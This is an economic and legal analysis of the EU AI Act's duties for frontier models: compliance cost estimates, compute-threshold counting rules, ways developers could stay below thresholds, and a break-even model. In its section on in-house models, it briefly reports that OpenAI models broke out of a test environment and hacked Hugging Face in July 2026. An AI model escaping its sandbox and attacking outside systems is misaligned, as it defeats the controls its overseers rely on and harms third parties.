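| Framework | Written safety policies, most with capability thresholds | Measurable risk tiers, forecasts of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far, an assessment at least once a year, an unredacted copy for the AI Office |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Loss of control and harmful manipulation for every provider |
| External testing | Some testing before release, by arrangement | Qualified outside evaluators for each systemic risk; free access for outside researchers after release |
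| Model report | System cards | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable, random samples from each evaluation, development plans for the next six months, regular updates |
| Security | Protection of model weights | A stated goal and a long list of measures, with reasons for any departure from it |
| Governance | Some internal or external oversight | Defined risk roles from the board down, with internal audit or an equivalent |
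| Incidents | Reports within 15 days, under California law | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious security breaches |

Harmful manipulation may be the least familiar of the mandatory risks. In METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA had policies that covered it. Other companies may need to develop tests for whether a model can distort the behaviour of large numbers of people, which is harder to measure than whether it can break into a computer.

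Security could cost more than all of The Future Society's items combined. Providers must at least be able to withstand an attack by about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The Code's list includes a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and a team that responds to alerts. Leading labs already do much of this because the weights are among their most valuable assets. The Code requires none of this security for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Providers can also stop protecting a model's weights once they publish them.

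The governance rules require more reorganisation than spending. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give a board committee oversight of systemic risk and appoint a senior risk executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission compares these arrangements with best practice in other safety-critical industries, so companies can hire people who have done the job elsewhere.

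The duties are somewhat lighter for small and mid-sized companies, which may write less detailed reports, make one board member responsible instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also saves them some drafting, since anyone may copy it and it marks which passages come from the Code and which from California's SB 53.

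A provider of any size can skip external evaluation and the six-monthly report updates if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already qualified as a safe reference. The provider must know the reference model in detail, so it will usually have to use one of its own. A company crossing the threshold for the first time may not have a suitable one.

The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. A smaller company that crosses the threshold takes on duties designed for some of the richest companies in the world. France's Mistral may be an example. It received an F in the 2026 safety index, as did xAI and DeepSeek, while Anthropic came first with a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The grades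 cover more than the Code does, but they suggest that Mistral has more left to do. Even so, CSET lists Mistral among the companies that voiced support for the Code in July 2025, which suggests that it did not expect ruinous costs.

### Delay

A short delay can cost as much as all the evaluations and paperwork. If a new model brings in €50 million of gross profit during its one year on the market, each week lost from that year costs about €1 million, as much as The Future Society's whole estimate.

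The duties might not delay a well-prepared provider. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the provider can run several at once and begin with an early version of the model. It must approve its framework two weeks before release, but can do so while testing continues. It can submit the full model report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

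Failing a test costs more. If we use The Future Society's failure rate of 50% and allow a month to repair and retest the model, the expected delay is about two weeks, which costs €2 million in this example. Not all of that cost is due to the law, since most companies in METR's comparison had already promised to hold back a model they could not make safe.

Changing a released model can also cause delays. If a provider deliberately makes a change that undermines the model's original safety case, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. This could be a nuisance for a company that improves its models every few weeks. Models released before August 2025 must also comply by August 2027, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, though a provider might prefer to retire them.

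### Fines and the Commission's access

The maximum fine is never less than €15 million, so it is proportionally heaviest for companies with annual turnover below €500 million, for which €15 million is more than 3% of turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be 15% of turnover.

A company that tries to comply should count only the remaining risk of a penalty. A 1% chance each year of a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €150,000 a year. The real probability is unknown, but the Commission cannot pursue many providers at once. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also lists a recall among the possible penalties, and a provider with large European sales could lose far more from a recall than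 from a fine.

Giving the Commission access to a model takes some staff time, which would cost about €34,000 a month at The Future Society's rate for helping outside evaluators. The information the provider hands over is worth much more. Its model report must describe how it trained the model and what techniques it plans to use over the next six months. The report must also cover anything that materially changes the risk landscape, and the Code's examples include a new design that greatly improves efficiency. EU law requires the Commission to keep the report confidential, but it could leak, just as information reported under the American rule could. With the same invented odds and value, the expected loss would again be about €1 million a year.

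### Models that never leave the company

The duties may also cover models that a company uses only in-house. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are out of scope. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident.

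The Code defines "use" of a model to include use by the provider itself, and signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Light, automated tests are enough for much of development, but a full assessment is due before release and again when something important changes.

If the Act does apply, a lab cannot avoid the duties by keeping a model private, and some of the cost will fall directly on research. A lab may train several large models for each one it releases. Testing and securing all of them would be a larger burden than doing so only for the models it releases.

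### Low, middle and high estimates

The range below is for a provider that releases one new model a year, trained with just over 10^25 FLOP, and earns €50 million of gross profit from it. The evaluation costs use The Future Society's rates, and other staff cost €200,000 a year each. Most of the remaining inputs are assumptions, and the security figures are especially uncertain.

| First-year cost, € million | Low | Middle | High |
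|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| External evaluation | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| Documentation and quality management | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Monitoring, incident reports and governance | 0 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| Security | 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Delay | 0 | 0.96 | 7.69 |
| Expected fines | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Commission access and risk of leaks | 0 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Models used only in-house | 0 | 0 | 1.24 |
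| **Total** | **0.3** | **3.8** | **22** |
| Share of a €234 million investment | 0.1% | 1.6% | 9% |
| Share of a $7 million training run | 5% | 59% | 340% |

In the low-cost case, the provider already has a framework and good security, and it routinely tests models before release. It needs one more month of internal evaluation, an outside evaluation and some extra documents, and it still releases on time.

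In the **middle** case, the provider pays the full amount The Future Society estimates. It also hires three people for monitoring and governance and five for security, and spends three months helping the Commission examine the model. It releases the model a week late and faces a 1% chance of a €15 million fine.

In the **high estimate**, the provider starts with almost nothing in place. Internal evaluation takes twice as long as The Future Society assumed. Each of the four mandatory risks needs a three-month external evaluation, and half of these must be repeated. The provider hires ten people for monitoring and governance and twenty for security, and spends €2 million on security equipment and outside reviews. The release is eight weeks late. There is a 5% chance of a €15 million fine, and the risk of leaks adds €1 million. Supporting the Commission takes all year. Two in-house models need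 the same evaluations as a released one, at The Future Society's price.

For a leading lab, the staff costs are probably near the low estimate. The middle estimate is more realistic for a company crossing the threshold for the first time. Costs would reach the high estimate only if a lot went wrong in the same year, and delay and security make up well over half of that estimate.

Only part of this cost recurs with each model. In the middle case, evaluations, documents and delay cost about €1.6 million, and a company would bear that cost again for a second model. The other €2.2 million or so is mostly for staff and systems that the company needs once it has any model above the threshold. A company that already has such a model would therefore save much less by keeping its next one below the threshold.

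Delay costs larger companies more. If a model earned €5 billion of gross profit in a year, one lost week would cost about €96 million, 25 times the middle estimate. The largest labs already spend weeks on testing, so the law may not delay them at all. But if the Commission did hold up one of their releases, the lost profit would far exceed the other costs in the table.

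## What would a developer give up by staying below a threshold?

A bigger training run usually produces a better model, so a developer that trims a run to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model or has to wait for better methods. Recent estimates imply that a developer that wants to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP but stops at the EU's threshold of 10^25, a fivefold cut, is set back by between five months and a little over two years. The developer can make up part of the difference with methods that need less training compute. The EU's counting rules cover some of these methods but not others.

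### The effect of a smaller training run

Developers use a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller training runs, to predict how a run's size will affect the model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it was not trained on. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one.

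The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. No amount of training removes the 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as N and D grow.

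A developer with a fixed amount of compute C must divide it between N and D, since C ≈ 6ND. At the best split, both terms shrink at the same rate as C grows, with an exponent of (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154:

reducible loss ∝ C^−0.154

Cutting compute fivefold therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 5^0.154 ≈ 1.28, a rise of 28%.

The exact figure is uncertain. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, rebuilt the data from DeepMind's charts and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which make the rise 33%. Chinchilla had corrected an earlier law from OpenAI that recommended too little training text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier law was wrong partly because its experiments used small models. The Chinchilla experiments were also far smaller than 10^25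 FLOP, so applying their results at that scale carries some of the same risk.

Even a precise figure for the loss would be a poor guide to revenue. At this scale most of the loss is irreducible, so on DeepMind's formula the total rises only from about 1.81 to 1.85, or 2%. But a small change in loss can matter a lot or not at all. Heim and Koessler note that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls, and that on a few tasks models get worse with size before they get better. If the smaller model narrowly fails at a job customers would pay for, the developer loses all the revenue from that job, but if both models can do it, the developer loses nothing and has a model that is cheaper to run.

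Developers already accept a higher loss to get a model that takes less computation to run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. For the same training compute, DeepMind's formula gives the lowest loss at about 16 billion parameters, but a model of that size would need more than 20 times as much computation for every word it generated.

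### The cost in time

The cut also has a price in time, namely how long the developer must wait until 10^25 FLOP buys what 5 × 10^25 buys today. Better training methods and data, together known as algorithmic progress, keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. If it falls by a factor of r every year, a developer that cuts its compute by a factor of k must wait

log k / log r years.

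For a fivefold cut and a threefold yearly improvement, this comes to 1.5 years. Threefold was a common estimate in 2024, but several newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, and says the guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait after a fivefold cut |
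|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues' results at 10^23 FLOP, as Epoch AI converts them | 2.23× | 2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 11 months to 2.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 11 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 8 months (5 months to 2.3 years) |
| MIRI's headline figure | 60× | 5 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its range from a 2024 study. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute focused on catastrophic risks from AI. It measures how quickly later models matched a capability that earlier ones had reached, and a developer waiting below a threshold would be catching up in the same way. But according to Epoch AI, the MIRI author's overall guess is 20×. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates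 about 3×, but it uses the prices of running models, which may not track the compute needed to train them.

The data behind all these estimates are limited. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analyst could take such a pair of models as evidence that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year. The gap more likely reflects a difference between the two companies' methods. That is encouraging for a developer considering a fivefold cut in compute, because good methods can sometimes make up for the cut without waiting for further advances in the field.

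Waiting may also bring less than the averages suggest. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods and found that most improvements helped little. The improvements they tested that worked equally well at every size added up to less than a tenfold gain. By their extrapolation, 88% of the progress they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between parameters and text. Developers gained so much from these changes partly because they kept moving to larger runs, which a developer below a fixed threshold can't do. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the experiments did not cover better data or post-training, which Ho thinks matter a great deal.

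A regulator could also take away the benefit of waiting by lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must do this once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below the threshold. If the threshold fell as fast as methods improved, a developer that stayed below it would never catch up with today's larger models.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows training compute for leading language models growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a rival that uses five times the threshold today would use 25 times the threshold in a year. With threefold yearly progress, a developer below the threshold would then wait 2.9 years to match the rival's newest model, instead of 1.5. With tenfold progress, the wait would be 17 months instead of eight.

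The cost depends heavily on how large a model the developer would otherwise have trained:

| Planned compute | Cut needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Rise in reducible loss | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2× | 3% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5× | 28% | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| 10^26 | 10× | 42% | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10^27 | 100× | 103% | 4.2 years | 2 years |

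A smaller run also costs less, which offsets some of the loss. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, the developer in the second row saves $28 million. It presumably expected the extra compute to be worth more than that, since it planned to buy it. For a developer just above the threshold, the extra compute may be worth only slightly more than it costs, so the developer could give it up with little net loss.

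### What counts toward the EU threshold

Recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that guides how to read the law, defines cumulative compute broadly. The definition covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model produces). In guidelines based on this definition, the European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

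Erben and colleagues had proposed a narrower test. They would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would leave out computation used to create material that a developer could reuse to train other models.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
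| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts only if the data depend on the state of the model in training |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Same test as for private data |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training a separate model that grades answers | Does not count | Counts only if the two models train each other |
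| Experiments that only teach researchers something | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training models that the developer then merges into one | Counts | Counts, with any shared part counted once |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training as work on the same model. A provider therefore cannot release a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, train it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and restart the count by calling the result a new model.

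A model close to the threshold may fall above or below it depending on how the provider measures compute. The Commission lets providers choose their method and accepts estimates that are, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer planning 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore find a defensible method that puts the model below the threshold without changing the model.

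Erben and colleagues warn that counting rules can also push research away from methods that use a lot of compute now but might bring benefits later. Their example is merging, in which a developer trains two models separately and combines them. The compute used to train both is added together, but the merged model is not twice as capable. A developer near the threshold would therefore have a reason to avoid merging even where it is good engineering.

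### More efficient designs and data

The most straightforward way to do more below the threshold is to make each operation more useful. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, cite an earlier estimate that a mixture-of-experts design saves about half the compute. Developers can also improve their data by filtering out poor text, choosing a better mix of subjects or writing examples of the skills they want. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that enlarging an existing model instead of starting again saves 20% to 76% of the compute. The EU rules count the original model's training toward the total, so the developer gains only the compute actually saved.

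Some techniques make training cheaper without reducing the number of operations counted toward the threshold. For example, halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the speed of suitable chips, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

This route mainly requires research. A developer can spend any amount of compute on experiments that lead to a more efficient training method, and none of it counts toward the threshold as long as the experiments contribute only "lessons learnt by humans". This gives a developer near the threshold an extra reason to spend compute on finding efficient methods instead of on a bigger final run. But developers above the threshold also want efficient methods, because they can use the saved compute to train better models. Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has generally used its efficiency gains to train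 larger models instead of spending less on compute.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation can save much more compute, because a smaller model that learns from a larger one, its teacher, needs much less training on raw text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators should allow for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in ways like this.

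The EU rules leave out the compute that went into training the teacher but include the compute the teacher uses to write private training data. This can make a large difference. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens for a student with 100 billion parameters. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, against six for learning from one:

- Writing the data takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
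- Training the student takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The student's training is well below the EU threshold, but adding the teacher's writing brings the total to 2.6 × 10^25, far above it. If the teacher wrote ten drafts of everything and the developer kept the best, the writing alone would come to 2 × 10^26, because discarded drafts count. Large-scale distillation with private data is therefore a poor way to stay below the threshold. Distillation on a smaller scale still works. If the teacher wrote only one trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 8 × 10^24.

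The exception for public data gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. If the developer in the first example published its 10 trillion tokens, the compute used to generate them would no longer count, and its total would fall back to 6 × 10^24. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. As Erben and colleagues fear, a developer could use the exception to comply only formally, though it would have to give its rivals the data for free.

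The rule is also hard to apply when the teacher model belongs to another company. A developer that buys the model's answers usually doesn't know how many parameters it has, so the developer can only guess how much compute the answers took.

Distillation has a more basic limit, because someone has to train the teacher model. Epoch AI points out that distillation lets a developer reach an existing capability with less compute but does not by itself improve on the best capabilities. A company that keeps all its models below the threshold must therefore use someone else's large teacher, and one that trains its own may already have duties for that model. The Commission also might not always treat the student as a separate model, since its guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that blur where one model ends and the next begins.

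### Heavier post-training

Post-training adds skills after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The gains can be large for the compute used. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which would more than make up for a fivefold cut.

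They nevertheless recommended in 2024 that thresholds count only pre-training, because fine-tuning then typically used about 1% as much compute and measuring every fine-tuned version would have been inconvenient. That reasoning is much weaker now. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If the law ignored post-training, a developer could stop pre-training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and then do any amount of post-training.

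The law also counts the model's practice attempts, which matters just as much. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, by Erben and colleagues' figures. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Both the Commission's rule on private synthetic data and Erben and colleagues' test would count the compute used to choose moves.

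Under the EU's rules, then, post-training helps a developer below the threshold only because it achieves more per operation. The one gap is that the rules do not count the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that often grade answers in reinforcement learning. A developer could put more effort into its graders and less into the model itself, though no source here gives evidence of how much that would save.

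### Building on another developer's model

A developer can also take a model that another company has released and train it further. The Commission treats the developer as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the additional training used more than a third of the original model's compute. If the developer can't find out or estimate that compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk.

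The one-third rule is relative to the original model's training compute, so companies that modify the largest models can add the most compute before it applies. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Another company could add up to 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold, and would not normally become the provider. If it added more, it would take on the systemic-risk duties, because the original model was already above the threshold.

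The rule can also leave a gap below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25. The second company used less than a third of the original compute, and the first company did not do the extra training. The guidelines do not make clear that either company would have to notify the Commission.

An allowance of a third of the original compute is generous. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant improvement of only about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute, and they proposed that US rules count fine-tuning above 15%. The Commission reasons that a change using more than a third is likely to alter a model's risks in ways the original provider could not foresee, but it acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

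The commercial drawback is that the developer depends on which models others choose to release and on what terms, and its competitors can start from the same model. Building on a released model is therefore a better fit for a company that wants to adapt a good model to a particular market than for one that wants to have the best model.

### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute on each answer, by having the model reason at length first or write many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. If the same relationship held for smaller changes, making up for a fivefold cut in training compute would take roughly 5 to 11 times as much compute per answer.

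The developer pays for training once but pays for every answer. Suppose an answer costs a tenth of a cent. Making up for the fivefold cut would add between 0.4 and 1 cent to each answer, so the $28 million saved on training would be gone after about 3 to 7 billion answers. A service that handles 100 million questions a day would reach that total in four to ten weeks. These numbers are only illustrative, but this route seems to suit specialised products with few, valuable questions better than a mass-market chatbot.

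This computation does not count toward any of the thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the EU's cutoff may miss the real source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpret "cumulative compute" quite broadly. But a model usually needs training to reason well, and that training does count. The same kind of search also counts when a developer uses it to produce private training data.

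Caputo also thought that pre-training runs might stop getting larger, in which case thresholds would lose much of their purpose. But Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 still show total training compute growing fivefold a year. Developers seem to be continuing large training runs while also using more compute when their models are in use.

### Is compute hard to circumvent?

Heim and Koessler list being hard to circumvent among the advantages of compute thresholds. They argue that a smaller training run produces a weaker model, assuming the design and training method stay the same. By contrast, a developer could deliberately make a model do badly on a particular test without making it much worse overall.

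A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can change its methods, and the range of methods available has widened a lot since 2024. Reasoning models are the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that their early gain in compute efficiency was roughly tenfold on some mathematics and science tests. GPT-5 was better than its predecessor and used less training compute. There is no sign that OpenAI did this to avoid regulation, but it shows that a leading company can release a better model with less training compute.

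Heim's position seems to have shifted a little. In a 2025 study, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, still list resistance to circumvention as a strength of compute thresholds. But they also say that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, citing reasoning at the time of use and synthetic data.

The claim is stronger for a developer that wants to stay at the frontier. Nearly every method that improves a model of 10^25 FLOP also improves one of 10^26, so the smaller model may match last year's best and still be worse than this year's. The gains from different methods also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, they got a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. A developer therefore probably can't make up for a 100-fold cut in compute by combining five or six techniques.

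A developer that built a highly capable model while staying below the thresholds would fall outside the California and New York laws, but the European Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it noticed how capable the model was.

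## When is a fixed burden large enough to make staying below worthwhile?

A developer that stays below a threshold avoids the cost of the duties but gives up some of the value of a larger model. If it planned a run only slightly above the threshold, a burden of a few hundred thousand dollars can make staying below the better choice. If it planned a run ten times as large as the threshold, the burden would have to be at least tens of millions of dollars. A model from the economics of taxation gives the break-even point for runs between these sizes.

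Economists call a threshold like this a notch, a point at which a small increase in size brings a fixed cost. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) contrasts notches with kinks, where only the cost of each further unit changes. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a notch because the first operation over it brings all the systemic-risk duties. If the EU instead charged for each operation above 10^25, the threshold would be a kink, and a developer just over it would pay almost nothing.

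The model comes from *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), a study of Pakistan's income tax. Crossing into a higher bracket there raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, so someone just above a cutoff could take home more by earning less. Everyone whose income would otherwise fall between the cutoff and some higher point does best to earn exactly the cutoff amount. A person at that higher point is indifferent between staying and moving down to the cutoff, so comparing that person's gains and losses from moving shows how far above the cutoff the tax increase affects what people earn.

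### The break-even formula

Suppose a developer can buy any amount of compute C at a price p per operation. The resulting model has a value V(C), which is everything the developer will earn from it minus the cost of running it for users. Larger runs are worth more, but with diminishing returns:

V(C) = a × C^γ, with γ between 0 and 1

If γ is 0.3, for example, doubling the compute raises the model's value by 23%.

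Without a law, the developer chooses the amount C* at which one more operation is worth exactly what it costs. This condition fixes a, and the value becomes:

V(C) = (pC* / γ) × (C / C*)^γ

Now suppose the developer cuts the run to the threshold T, and let r = T/C* be the fraction of the planned run that remains. The model's value falls by (pC*/γ) × (1 − r^γ), while the compute bill falls by pC* × (1 − r). The lost profit is the difference between the two. If S is the compute bill for a run exactly at the threshold, then pC* = S/r, and so:

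lost profit = (S / r) × [(1 − r^γ) / γ − (1 − r)]

The developer stays at the threshold only if the burden B is larger than this.

If a developer wants to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP and compute costs $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, the run costs $14 million and, with γ = 0.3, produces a model worth $46.7 million. Halving the run lowers the model's value by $8.8 million but saves $7 million of compute, so the developer loses about $1.8 million. A fixed burden above that amount makes the smaller run more profitable.

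A developer that planned a run just above the threshold would lose very little by stopping at the threshold, because the last operations in a well-planned run are worth barely more than they cost. For example, a developer that planned 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would lose only about $6,000 by stopping at 10^25. Close to the threshold, the loss grows roughly with the square of the excess, so if a developer planned to exceed the threshold by twice as much, it would take about four times the burden to make stopping worthwhile.

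All these figures are illustrations. There is no known measurement of γ for AI models, and a model's value may jump when it becomes good enough for a new kind of work.

### Current prices

At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed for an H100 chip, $7 million buys 3.9 million chip-hours. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that many chip-hours, the chips would have to run at about 72% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, far above what developers usually achieve. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main training run on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

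Rents have also risen, although the earlier trend implied they would fall. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that H100 rents rose 40% in 2026 as demand for AI services jumped. The firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a composite price of $2.82 an hour. At that price and 35% of rated speed, the run costs about $23 million. Nvidia's newer B200 rents for $3.68 an hour but is about 2.3 times as fast, so the run costs about $13 million on it.

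S leaves out staff costs, which Epoch AI found in 2024 to be 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. The omission matters little here because a developer pays its researchers about the same whether the final run uses 10^25 FLOP or five times as much.

The lost profit is proportional to S, so higher compute prices raise the break-even burden:

| Planned run, as a multiple of the threshold | 10^25, 2024 price ($7 million) | 10^25, current prices ($13–23 million) | 10^26, 2024 price ($70 million) | 10^26, current prices ($130–230 million) |
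|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | $0.09 million | $0.2–0.3 million | $0.9 million | $1.7–3 million |
| 1.5× | $0.5 million | $0.9–1.7 million | $5 million | $9–17 million |
| 2× | $1.8 million | $3.3–5.8 million | $18 million | $33–58 million |
| 5× | $17 million | $31–55 million | $167 million | $310–548 million |
| 10× | $53 million | $99–175 million | $534 million | $1.0–1.8 billion |

At 2024 prices, a burden of $1 million would make staying below worthwhile for runs of up to about 1.7 times the EU threshold or 1.2 times the American one. At current prices, the limits would be only about 1.4 to 1.5 times the EU threshold and 1.1 to 1.2 times the American one. The $50,000 of paperwork in the proposed federal rule would have affected only runs within about 5% of the threshold.

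The low, middle and high estimates of the cost of the EU duties were €0.3 million, €3.8 million and €22 million. If we count a euro as a dollar and treat each estimate as a fixed sum, staying below the threshold would be worthwhile at current prices for developers that want runs of up to about 1.3, 2 and 4 times the threshold, respectively. Even under the high estimate, it would not be worthwhile for a developer that wants 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is five times the threshold.

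### How much does γ matter?

A lower γ makes the break-even burden larger, which may seem backwards. If returns to compute diminish quickly and the last operation is still worth its price, then the operations before it must have been worth much more, and the developer loses those too. At $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, the burden needed is:

| Planned run | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
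| 2 × 10^25 | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | $1.2 million |
| 5 × 10^25 | $24 million | $17 million | $11 million |
| 10^26 | $81 million | $53 million | $33 million |

The reach of a $1 million burden hardly changes, rising from 1.6 times the EU threshold at γ = 0.1 to 1.9 times at γ = 0.5.

Company accounts give a rough idea of γ, because in this model γ is also the share of a trained model's value that the developer spends on compute for the final run. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese companies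 Z.ai and MiniMax. Even if Anthropic had spent the whole $10 billion on R&D, and 22.6% of that on final runs, those runs would have cost only 13% of its revenue.

This suggests a γ near 0.1 for a leading lab, so the burden needed to keep it below the threshold is probably larger than the figures for γ = 0.3. But the percentages come from other companies and earlier years, and a company that earns little from its models could have a much higher γ.

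### Delay and lost sales

Kleven and Waseem distinguish between a pure notch, which costs everyone above the line the same amount, and a proportional notch, which takes a share of everything they earn. Writing a safety framework is close to a pure notch. Delaying a release is closer to a proportional one, because each lost week costs more when the model is more valuable. So is losing access to a market, and Stan notes that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the European market.

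With γ = 0.3, a developer that wants to use twice the threshold would stay below it only if exceeding it meant losing at least about 4% of the model's value. The figure rises to about 15% for a developer that wants five times the threshold and 24% for one that wants ten times. If the model would otherwise earn money evenly over one year, these losses equal delays of about two, eight and 13 weeks. Chip prices cancel out of the calculation, so the results are the same at either threshold.

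Delay could therefore discourage much larger runs than paperwork could. An eight-week delay might lead a developer to cut its run by 80% even if the evaluations cost almost nothing. Since none of these laws requires approval before release, a delay that long would have to come from failed tests, poor preparation or intervention by the regulator.

### Resizing a run and changing research direction

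Staying below a threshold for one run may only require using fewer chips or stopping sooner. The developer can keep the same researchers working on the same methods, and train a larger model next time. Changing research direction means moving people and experiments to other methods, and the benefits come over many models. The burden also has to be large enough to matter alongside the expense of compute, which is a much older reason to use less of it.

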